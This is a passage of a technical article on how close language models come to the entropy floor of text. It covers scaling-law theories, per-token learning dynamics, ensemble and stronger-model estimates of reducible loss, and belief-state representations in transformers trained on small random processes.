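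Scheibner and colleagues tested three released models, OLMo 2 1B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves on at most a hundredth as much data as the others. For web text, they took 30,000 strings from C4, each 4,096 tokens long (2,048 for their own model), and averaged the loss at each position. They repeated the analysis on eight other collections, including Wikipedia, news and poetry.

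At 100 characters of context, the losses on C4 were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly up to the longest contexts, about 10,000 characters, and no model showed a plateau. Three of the four models differed considerably below 100 characters but agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000. The loss on poetry was higher and, unlike the loss on C4, seemed to approach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues couldn't tell whether this comes from poetry itself or from how much of each genre the models had trained on.

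About half of the decline came from most tokens becoming slightly easier to predict as the context grew, and about half came from a growing share of tokens becoming almost certain. Rules of spelling and grammar don't seem to explain the second effect, because almost certain tokens didn't appear when the context was short.

A weakness of this design is that a token with more context also comes later in its string. If late parts of web pages are easier to predict for other reasons, some of the decline isn't due to context. Another measurement supports the effect without using any model. Scheibner and colleagues counted how often each pair of characters occurred at a given distance, using about a billion samples. Most of the correlation disappeared within 5 to 10 characters, but a small remainder persisted over thousands. In C4, this remainder fell as the distance to the power −0.12, so about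 three-quarters of it was left at ten times the distance.

Neither result shows what the models use the distant text for. They might be keeping track of people and events, or they might be identifying the topic and style shared by the whole document more precisely as they read more. Scheibner and colleagues note that the second explanation would require the remaining entropy to be under half a bit per character once a predictor knew the topic and style exactly.

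For three of the four models, the average uncertainty in the predictions closely matched the average loss. The two are equal for any fully *calibrated* model, meaning one where tokens given a probability of 70% occur 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. As *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* points out, this includes a model that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. A close match therefore doesn't show that a model's probabilities are nearly the true ones, and we can't use the model's uncertainty to estimate the entropy of text.

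### What the statistics of text predict

Scheibner and colleagues also followed their own model through training. At short contexts the loss soon came close to its final value, while at long contexts it improved much more slowly. A theory by Cagnetta and colleagues predicts this difference, as well as how fast the loss falls as the amount of training data grows.

The theory uses two measurements of a text and models each as a power law. The first is the correlation between two tokens, which falls with the distance $n$ between them as $n^{-\beta}$. The second is the entropy $H_n$ of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens. As $n$ grows, $H_n$ approaches a limit $H_\infty$, and the difference $H_n-H_\infty$ falls as $n^{-\gamma}$.

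A model trained on $D$ tokens can learn to use a correlation only if it stands out from sampling noise, which shrinks as $D^{-1/2}$. Setting $n^{-\beta}$ equal to $D^{-1/2}$ gives the longest distance the model can use, $n^*\propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its remaining excess loss comes mainly from what lies beyond, and

$$L(D)-H_\infty\;\propto\;(n^*)^{-\gamma}\;\propto\;D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

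For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measurements were $\gamma=0.325$ and $\beta=0.88$, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, they were $\gamma=0.265$ and $\beta=0.94$, which give 0.141. Small transformers trained on these texts followed the predicted curves well, although the predictions were not fitted to the models' overall losses. At these rates, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and about 140 times as much for Wikipedia.

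The experiments reached distances of only a few tens of tokens, so it is unknown whether the theory holds for current models, which have contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The theory predicts how fast the loss approaches its floor, $H_\infty$, but not the value of that floor. Cagnetta and colleagues leave $H_\infty$ out when they rescale their curves to compare them.

The theorem of Sharan and colleagues on short memories bounds the extra loss from forgetting distant text by $I/\ell$, where $I$ is the mutual information between past and future and $\ell$ is the length of the window. If the power law for $H_n$ held at every length with $\gamma$ below 1, this bound would be infinite, because $I$ is the sum of $H_n-H_\infty$ over all $n$. The extra loss would then shrink as $\ell^{-\gamma}$ instead. With the Wikipedia value of $\gamma$, a window ten times as long would reduce it by only 46%,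 compared with 90% if it were proportional to $1/\ell$. Distant text would therefore matter more in natural language than in a process with finitely many hidden states.

But a power law in the loss doesn't require any such structure. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives one from word frequencies. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the $k$th most common word is roughly proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. Under broad assumptions, this implies that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, that the text's entropy contains a term that also grows as a power of length, and that a model's excess loss falls as a power of the amount of training data.

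Dębowski illustrates this with an artificial source, the Santa Fe process. The source has an endless list of yes-or-no facts, each settled by a coin toss. Each token identifies one fact and its answer, and some facts appear far more often than others, following Zipf's law. A predictor's loss on an answer is one bit the first time the fact appears and zero after that. This extra loss occurs only when the next fact is new to the predictor, and the probability of that after $t$ tokens falls as $t^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$.

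With values of $\alpha$ suggested by measurements of real text, the exponent is about 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.076 for real models, so the match is rough. But the example shows that a predictor can follow a smooth power law all the way to the floor by filling in a lookup table. The facts in this source are unrelated, so there is nothing else to learn from it.

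### A floor for recent web text

In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo fitted a loss floor to much more recent models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They used 96 passages of English prose from an August 2026 web crawl. Each page had to mention a date from that summer, so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. The models saw at most 1,024 tokens of each passage, and the first 64 served only as context.

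The fit used 28 sets of models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters each. It assumed one floor for all the models and a separate curve for each family. Part of each curve came from measuring how much similar models disagree. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte. To test how precisely the data determined the floor, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fixed it at other values and refitted the curves. Floors from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted nearly as well, with a squared error at most 26% above the minimum. They then lowered the top of the range to 0.334, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had achieved that loss on the same passages.

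The reducible loss of the larger models depends on which floor in this range is right. The table gives the reducible loss as a percentage of each model's total loss.

| Model | Loss (nats per byte) | Reducible share if the floor is 0.260 | If it is 0.317 | If it is 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 34% | 20% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 26% | 10% | 5% |
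| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 24% | 7% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 22% | 5% | 0% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the reducible loss is about 0.016 nats per byte at the central estimate of the entropy floor and 0.074 at the lowest. It is zero at the highest because that estimate is the model's own loss, so the zero isn't evidence that the model predicts perfectly. A better model would lower the highest estimate.

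The choice of floor also affects how much closer one model appears to be to perfect prediction than another. At the central estimate, Qwen2.5-72B has 4.7 times as much reducible loss as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, but at the lowest floor it has only 1.8 times as much.

The range of 0.260 to 0.334 probably understates the uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat it only as a sensitivity range, because they didn't weight the models in the fit by how precisely each loss was known. The range also depends on the curves keeping their assumed form well below the losses used to fit them. Even Qwen2.5-72B, at 0.395, is larger and has a lower loss than any model in the fit.

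### What else the constant can contain

A fit can't separate the entropy of the text from any other part of the loss that stays the same across the models. Limited training data can add such a part. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that predict one byte at a time, on web pages selected for educational quality. Their working estimate of the floor for these models was 0.411 nats per byte. If the training data are fixed at about 8.5 billion bytes and only the models grow, the curve levels off at 0.657 instead. Someone who varied only model size could have mistaken the extra 0.246 for randomness in the text.

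Context length has a similar effect. The floor of 0.317 applies to predictors with at most 1,024 tokens of context. Scheibner and colleagues found that loss keeps falling as context grows well beyond that, so the floor for a predictor with a whole book as context is presumably lower. A shorter context can also change how models rank. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has the lowest loss on the recent passages, but in the byte-level study's tests, which used 512-byte contexts, its loss was 0.682 bits per byte, higher than Kimi-K2-Base's 0.638.

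The floor also depends on the text. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the fit on C4, another collection of cleaned English web pages, they got a floor of 0.385 nats per byte. The two floors differ by 0.068 nats per byte, about four times the central estimate of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's reducible loss, so researchers can't use the floor from one collection to judge how well a model predicts another.

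The architecture can also cause error that larger models don't reduce. In Christiano's game of rock-paper-scissors with an encrypted move, every ordinary network would have a loss of log₂ 3 bits, so a curve fitted to their losses would put the lowest possible loss there, although it is actually zero.

These causes all make the fitted floor too high. The floor can also be too low, for example if the loss falls steadily over the range that researchers have tested and then levels off sooner than the formula predicts. A fitted floor is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy of text.

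### Floors for limited computers

The encrypted game raises the question of whether the entropy is the right floor for a real network. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a version for predictors with limited computing time. Let $X$ be a random dataset and $T$ a time limit. Among all programs that can compute the probability of a dataset, and generate one, within that time, they choose the program $P^*$ that minimises

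$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's probabilities.

The *time-bounded entropy* is the expected length of the data when encoded with the program $P^*$. This is the part of the data that looks random to a predictor with that much time. The *epiplexity* is the length of $P^*$, which measures how much structure such a predictor can extract. A pattern counts as structure only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe, so the time-bounded entropy can be slightly higher than the lowest loss a longer program could reach.

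The difference from ordinary entropy is largest for pseudorandom numbers. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from real coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the string has $n$ bits, its time-bounded entropy for any polynomial-time predictor is almost exactly $n$, while its epiplexity is close to a small constant. Its ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed, so a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed have 256 bits of entropy. A predictor with unlimited time could try every seed and soon predict the string perfectly, but an efficient one would continue to have a loss of one bit per bit of the string. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as modern cryptography does.

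Encrypted text can also have much lower entropy than the loss an efficient predictor can reach. Suppose someone encrypts a 10,000-byte English message with a 256-bit key. If English has an entropy of 0.5 bits per byte, the message has 5,000 bits of entropy. The key adds at most 256 bits, so the encrypted version has at most 5,256 bits, or about 0.53 bits per byte. An efficient predictor without the key would still have a loss of 8 bits per byte.

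Even a little of this text can change how we interpret a model's loss. If it made up one byte in 1,000 of a corpus, it would add about 0.005 nats per byte to the reducible loss of every feasible model, about a third of the central estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. This added loss would be the same for models of every size, so a fit would include it in the floor. This is one reason to think a fitted floor is closer to the limit for efficient predictors than to the entropy. A model could reach that floor while its true reducible loss was well above zero.

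The level of the loss also doesn't show how much a model has learned. Files full of random passwords and keys give a high loss, but a model learns almost nothing from them. As a rough measure of epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues add up how far the loss is above its final value throughout training. If the loss averages 0.1 bits per token above its final value over a trillion tokens, the total is 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. This usually gives a larger figure than their more rigorous method, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly. The growth they can prove is much smaller. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, epiplexity for some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, a very slow rate.

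A predictor with limited computing power may also need to learn structure that isn't in the process that generated the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die. A predictor with unlimited time could apply the rules step by step. One that had to predict many steps ahead without time to simulate them would do better to learn about the objects that emerge, such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid but aren't part of the rules. So even a network whose loss was as close to the entropy of the data as its computing power allowed might track something other than the state that the rules act on.

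### The floor and single abilities

The floors for the recent web text range from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte, a width of 0.074. A single ability can lower the loss by far less than that. In the earlier corpus where a truth variable matters for one token in 1,000, ignoring it raises the loss by about 0.0003 nats per token, or roughly 0.00007 nats per byte, which is about a thousandth of the width of the range. Keeping track of whether a character is alive, Gwern's example, lowers the loss by no more than using the truth variable does.

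We could conclude from a total loss of 0.334 that a model must have such an ability only if we knew the entropy of text to within about 0.02% of that loss. Current estimates of the entropy are uncertain by more than a fifth of that loss.

We can compare two models on the same text without knowing the floor, because it cancels when we subtract one loss from the other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on the recent passages is 0.0065 nats per byte below Kimi-K2-Base's. But the choice of passages still adds noise. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared one model with the combined predictions of two smaller ones. The difference in loss was close to zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.0012 to 0.0014 nats per byte. An advantage of 0.00007 nats per byte would be far too small to detect in that comparison.

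The passages contain only about 90,000 scored tokens. A distinction that matters for one token in 1,000 would come up about 90 times, and one that matters for one in a million probably wouldn't come up at all. To test whether a model makes such a distinction, a researcher has to find the tokens that depend on it and measure the loss on them.

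## Which tokens hold the remaining reducible loss

A model's probabilities are enough to calculate its loss on a token, but not how much of that loss is reducible. Suppose a small model reads the sentences "The referee tossed the coin and it came up heads" and "The sum of 48,213 and 7,556 is odd", and gives "heads" and "odd" a probability of 1/2 each. Its loss is 1 bit on each word. None of the loss on "heads" is reducible, because no predictor could do better on average on a coin toss. The whole bit on "odd" is reducible, because the two numbers determine whether their sum is odd.

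Each text shows only one continuation, which isn't enough to tell these cases apart. If the same context came up thousands of times, a researcher could compare how often each token followed it with the model's probabilities, but most contexts longer than a few words occur only once. The loss on a single token can also make a worse model look better. A model that gave "heads" a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of only 0.15 bits on this toss, but if it always predicted that way, it would average 1.74 bits over many tosses.

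Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as how the loss on a token changes during training or what other models predict in the same context.

### Tokens whose loss stays high

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the losses of several models of different sizes from the open Pythia family on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens. These tokens added little to the average loss, most of which came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits.

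These figures are for total loss. If a sentence goes on to name one of 128 equally likely people, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 7 bits on the name. The tokens that hold most of the loss could therefore hold little of the reducible loss.

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, looked at how the loss on individual tokens changes during training. They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and measured its loss on the same 320,000 or so tokens after every billion. The tokens fell into four classes:

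| Loss on the token | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| High, then falling | 26% |
| Low, then rising | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Lin and colleagues thought the last class was probably hard to predict because of randomness in the text. But the loss would also stay high on arithmetic that a model of this size can't do. *ssToken* (2025), a later paper on choosing training tokens, describes the tokens that such methods leave out as "persistently difficult or noisy", which allows for both explanations.

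Lin and colleagues looked for the tokens worth training on by subtracting a reference model's loss from the loss of the model in training. If we average this difference over what could come next, the irreducible loss cancels, leaving the difference between the two models' reducible losses. If that average is 0.5 bits, at least 0.5 bits of the loss of the model in training are reducible. If it is zero, the two models have the same reducible loss, which may be large. The reference model had the same size and starting point as the model in training, so the comparison couldn't identify tokens that only a larger model can learn.

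Training only on the 60% of tokens with the largest difference raised TinyLlama's average score on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, from 21.6% to 38.1%. However, the reference model had trained on a curated set of mathematical text, so a large difference also marked tokens that resembled that text. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the web pages themselves and used its loss and uncertainty to filter out noisy tokens. The average on six of the tests then rose by at most 3.3 points, compared with 22.6 points on the same six with the curated reference. This suggests that most of the gain came from concentrating on mathematics rather than from leaving out unpredictable tokens.

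### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues proposed a hypothesis about what the remaining loss consists of. Suppose that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a network either has or lacks. In the simplest version, each token depends on just one of them. The $k$th most common skill matters for a fraction $p_k$ of tokens, which is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and networks learn the common skills first. If lacking a skill costs $c$ nats on every token that needs it, a network with the first $n$ skills has a reducible loss of

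$$R_n = c\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}.$$

All of this loss comes from a great many skills, each rarer than any the network has learned. The loss of the Pythia models fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.083. If $\alpha$ has that value, a network must learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its reducible loss.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which learning works this way. Each input selects one of 500 puzzles and supplies 100 bits. The answer is whether the sum of three of those bits is odd or even. The puzzle determines which three bits count, and some puzzles are much more common than others. Small networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly along a power law.

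The evidence from real text is weaker. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several skills at once, but they acknowledge that what networks learn may not be discrete. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the smallest Pythia model's parameters in training. If each group corresponds to a skill, the hypothesis predicts that group size should fall as a power of rank, with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But the researchers used only tokens on which the model's loss was already below 0.1 nats, so the groups cover only skills the model already had.

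*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the hypothesis predicts well how fast loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. This suggests that the time to learn a skill isn't simply inversely proportional to how often the skill comes up.

### When the loss on each token falls

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens on a much larger scale. They carried out more than 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. To the loss on each token $i$ of a fixed test set, they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

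$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of training steps, the amount of training data or the size of the model. The loss starts at $\ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i$, falls around $\tau_i$, the token's *learning time*, and ends at $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. A larger $\lambda_i$ means a more abrupt fall. The loss on the same token fell at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so learning times don't depend mainly on the seed.

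Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into four classes: already learned, learned early, learned late and not learned. The last class has the same problem as Lin and colleagues' tokens with persistently high loss, because it can include both random tokens and tokens that are too hard for the model to predict.

The learning times had a heavy-tailed distribution. Many tokens had early ones and progressively fewer had later ones, roughly following a power law. The falls themselves looked much alike once the researchers lined them up by learning time. They therefore replaced every token's fall with the average one and kept only the learning times. If $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of learning times and $g$ is the rate at which loss falls in an average token, the rate for the whole model should be

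$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The reconstruction closely matched the measured rate in all three settings. The first was a single run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. The second combined 50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and the third combined 60 models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. In further tests on a 19-million-parameter model with different data and tokenizers, the reconstruction explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the rate.

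Some of this agreement is expected, because the average of well-fitted curves has to be close to the average loss. The more informative result is that differences in the size and shape of the falls in loss hardly matter. If tokens learned late have falls about as large as the others, most of the loss that further training would remove is in tokens whose main fall is still to come.

That fits the hypothesis of discrete skills but doesn't establish it, because a single sigmoid can't distinguish one step from several small ones close together. It also can't capture a second fall after the run ends, so $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ may not be close to the floor.

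Learning times are useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues used a 290-million-parameter model to estimate them for a billion candidate tokens, then ranked text samples by the share of tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. From step 2,000 onwards, they trained more on the highest-ranked samples and less on the lowest. Test loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture, and about 12% faster when they kept adjusting the mixture based on how much the loss on each sample was likely to fall.

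### What models learn late

On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics and factual text, followed by explicit reasoning, questions and answers, and finally code. It learned common tokens earlier than rare ones. Wang and colleagues also measured how much context each token needs, defined as the shortest context that recovers 90% of the model's performance with the full context. Tokens that needed more context were learned later, and this trend continued beyond 256 tokens of context.

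Each of these comparisons covers only one feature. Models may learn reasoning text late because it requires inference, contains unusual words or depends on distant context, and the averages can't separate these explanations. The amount of each kind of text in the training mixture could matter too.

In an experiment with artificial data, Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, so every answer was a whole number from 0 to 22. The expressions had ten lengths, all equally common, which partly controlled for frequency. Only the answer counted towards the loss. The network learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. Under the hypothesis of discrete skills, learning order depends only on how often a skill is useful, so equally common lengths should not have produced such a clear order. The hypothesis could still hold if long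 expressions also require the skills used for short ones, because those skills would then be needed more often. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that some skills may depend on others.

How often examples appeared in training still mattered. When the researchers gave an extra ten percentage points of the training data to examples that the network was about to learn, it reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. Adding examples that were far too easy or too hard helped little.

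The same task shows that a persistently high loss is poor evidence that a token is random. A network that can't evaluate an expression minimizes its loss by giving each of the 23 answers the same probability. That loss is ln 23, or about 3.14 nats, the same as if the answer were random. But the expression determines the answer, so all of this loss is reducible. Wang and colleagues took partly trained networks and continued training them on data that included expressions no network had learned by the end of a full reference run. When they replaced the answers to those expressions with random wrong ones, the loss on the test set was almost the same over the next 10,000 steps. Solvable problems well beyond the network's current ability were therefore no more useful for training than noise.

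### Disagreement between models

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, which gave the fitted floor for recent web text, also estimates reducible loss in individual contexts. One of its methods uses an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models. The models in an ensemble might differ only in their random seed, for example. The method averages their log probabilities for each token and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. If $\bar L$ is the models' average loss, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of the combined prediction and $E$ the floor, then

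$$\bar L-E = (\bar L-L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}}-E).$$

The left-hand side is the models' average reducible loss. The difference $\bar L-L_{\text{pool}}$ is its *visible* part, which measures how much the models disagree. In each context it equals the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to the individual ones, so a researcher can calculate it without knowing the floor or the next token. The rest, $L_{\text{pool}}-E$, is the *invisible* part, which can't be measured by comparing the models' predictions.

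Suppose one model gives "odd" a probability of 0.9 for the sum above, and another gives it 0.1. Their average loss is 1.74 bits. Their combined prediction gives "odd" a probability of 1/2, with a loss of 1 bit, so 0.74 bits are visible and 1 bit is invisible. If both models give "odd" a probability of 1/2, they agree, and the whole bit is invisible.

An ensemble can't reveal errors that all its members make, for instance because they are all too small to do the sum. Such errors seem to make up most of the reducible loss. With the floor set at 0.334 nats per byte, the top of the fitted range, the ensemble revealed about 5% of the reducible loss for models with 7 million parameters and 15% for a pair with 6.9 billion. These figures include an adjustment for the small number of models in each ensemble. A lower floor would make these shares smaller.

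The visible share grows with model size because the invisible part shrinks faster. In the Delphi model family, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the visible part by 37% and the invisible part by 53%. This trend depends on the floor, but for the public models it would reverse only if the floor were below about 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family, and the fitted range starts at 0.260.

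Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also examined where in the text the disagreement occurs. They sorted positions into six groups by how uncertain another model, OLMo-7B, was about the next token, then compared Pythia ensembles across model sizes using the same groups. As the models grew, disagreement fell more slowly at the positions where OLMo-7B was most uncertain, so those positions accounted for a growing share of the total disagreement.

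A position can count as difficult because it requires hard reasoning or because many continuations are plausible, as after "My favourite film is". Models could go on disagreeing about the exact probabilities of thousands of film titles, which has little to do with reasoning, so the result does not show that larger models are left with the hard reasoning. It also covers only the visible part of the loss, which excludes difficult problems on which all the models fail in the same way.

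Disagreement could also be several times as high on specialised material as on ordinary web text. Such material includes chess games, chemical notation, folk tunes in letter notation and formal proofs.

### Comparing a model with a stronger one

The other method measures the KL divergence from a stronger model's predictions to a weaker model's in each context. If the stronger model's probabilities were the true ones, this divergence would equal the weaker model's reducible loss there. The table compares the methods on the coin toss and the sum, using a stronger model that assigns the true probabilities in both cases.

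| Context | Probabilities of "heads" or "odd" from two weaker models | Average reducible loss | Disagreement | Divergence from the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Sum | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Sum | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.74 bits | 0.74 bits | 1.74 bits |

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied this method to several families of models. They compared pairs of Qwen models of up to about 14 billion parameters each with the stronger Qwen2.5-72B, at 1,280 positions in recent web text. At the largest size, disagreement within the pair explained 54% of the variation in divergence across positions, while one model's own uncertainty explained only 10%. For the largest Pythia models tested, the figures were 35% and 27%. So the positions where a larger model is most uncertain are often not the ones where it has most to gain. In the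 small byte-level models, uncertainty predicted divergence better than disagreement did, perhaps because more of a very small model's uncertainty comes from what it hasn't learned.

This method can find errors that all the weaker models share, but it misses any that the stronger model makes too. If the stronger model also gives "odd" a probability of 1/2, the divergence is zero. Qwen2.5-72B has a reducible loss of about 0.06 to 0.13 nats per byte on recent web text, based on the range of fitted floors. The method can't locate the remaining loss of the best available model, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

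### Whether the last of the loss is reasoning

Gwern and nostalgebraist both considered whether the last small part of the loss contains the abilities people care about most. Models learned reasoning text later than ordinary prose, which offers some support for this idea but doesn't show that reasoning makes up most of the remaining loss. Wang and colleagues found that the median fall in loss was about the same for tokens from reasoning text (0.806) as for all tokens (0.815). The contribution of reasoning text therefore depends largely on how many such tokens the model has yet to learn, and names and obscure facts could easily outnumber them. The longest run by Wang and colleagues also stopped at 300 billion tokens. The best current models train on many times more text and have presumably learned much of what came late in that run.

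To test the claim directly, we would need to know how much of the remaining reducible loss comes from rare facts, long-range dependencies, copying and multi-step inference. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured any of these shares in natural text.

The closest evidence on rare facts is that models learn rare tokens later. This evidence is indirect, because a rare fact can consist of common tokens, such as the year a minor official died, and a rare token can be easy to predict if it is the end of an unusual word. Dębowski's artificial source of unrelated facts shows that a smooth power law can come entirely from facts the predictor hasn't seen yet, but it doesn't show how close natural text is to that case.

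Researchers know more about long-range dependencies. Scheibner and colleagues found that loss keeps falling as the context grows to about 10,000 characters, partly because models predict more tokens with near certainty. This measures how much models already gain from distant text, but no one knows how much more a perfect predictor would gain from it.

Copying is easier to isolate. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) looks at rare pairs of tokens that occur more than once in a window of 16,384 tokens. When an unusual first name reappears in a document, for example, a model can often predict the surname by copying the one that followed it earlier. The paper measures the loss on the second token of each repeated pair according to how far back the pair last occurred. In its main test, the first token doesn't appear between the two occurrences of the pair, so copying whatever followed it last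 time gives the right answer. Without that restriction, every model's performance worsened more steeply with distance.

The test had 117,588 cases with a distance of 32 to 64 tokens, but only 740 with a distance of about 8,000 to 16,000. Even if the loss per case were ten times as high at the longer distance, the short-distance cases would contribute about 16 times as much to the total. A model could therefore copy poorly over long distances with little effect on its average loss.

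Multi-step inference is the hardest of the four categories to measure. Most tokens in a worked solution are ordinary grammar and phrasing, so the average loss on such text doesn't isolate the loss on the reasoning steps. The categories also overlap. When a detective names the murderer in the last chapter, predicting the name may require inference from clues hundreds of pages earlier, but the name has already appeared many times, so it could also count as copying. Each category's share of the remaining loss would depend on how researchers classified such tokens.

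When the context completely determines a token, such as the result of a calculation, nearly all the loss on that token is reducible. But if such tokens are rare, a model could be bad at these calculations while almost all of its remaining loss comes from other tokens.

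## Experiments where the true generator is known

For natural text, nobody knows the floor (the lowest achievable loss) or the true state behind the words. Both can be known when a program generates the data. If the program picks each move in a board game from the legal ones with equal probability, the floor for that move is the logarithm of the number of legal moves. The first move in Othello has four legal options, so its floor is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The program can also record the board position after every move. Researchers can then measure how close a network's loss is to the floor and, separately, test whether the network represents the board position internally.

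Many of these studies report how often a network's preferred move is legal instead of its loss. If a network gives illegal moves a total probability of $m$ at some position, its reducible loss there is at least $-\ln(1-m)$. A reducible loss of 0.01 nats per move therefore limits the average probability of illegal moves to about 1%. But a network that never makes an illegal move can still have a high reducible loss, because it can give the legal moves the wrong probabilities.

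### Belief states in small random processes

Shai and colleagues tested their hypothesis about belief states on a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states, each with its own letter, A, B or C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

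Someone who sees only the letters can never be sure of the state but can calculate its probabilities with Bayes' rule. Let $\eta$ be the row of three probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting $x$. After the letter $x$, the new row is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the three states start out equally likely, an A changes the row to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first probability to 0.975, while a B in its place gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Plotted in a triangle, the rows for all possible sequences form a fractal.

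Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this process, with the ordinary next-token loss and a context of ten letters. They recorded the network's final 64-number vector for every possible input and fitted a linear function from these vectors to the true beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The result was similar when they fitted the function on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, all the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The error fell gradually during training and was smaller when the network's loss was closer to the exact optimum.

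However, Mess3 is an easy case, because the beliefs follow from the next-letter probabilities. The matrices imply that the probability of an A is $0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_A$, where $\eta_A$ is the probability of being in the A state, and the same formula holds for the other letters. Any network that predicts the next letter well must therefore contain something close to these beliefs by the time it produces its output. This world model isn't "emergent" by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because a simple function can extract it from the output.

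Their other process, Random–Random–XOR, is a better test. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in the next-bit probabilities explained only 31%. The whole pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the vectors from all the layers.

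Perfect prediction doesn't require a linear representation of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that a researcher built by hand, which solves the same task perfectly without one. The linear pattern must therefore come from training. All the tests used sequences that the processes can produce. They show only that the network represents the beliefs, because the researchers did not test whether it updates them by anything like Bayes' rule.

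### The board inside OthelloGPT

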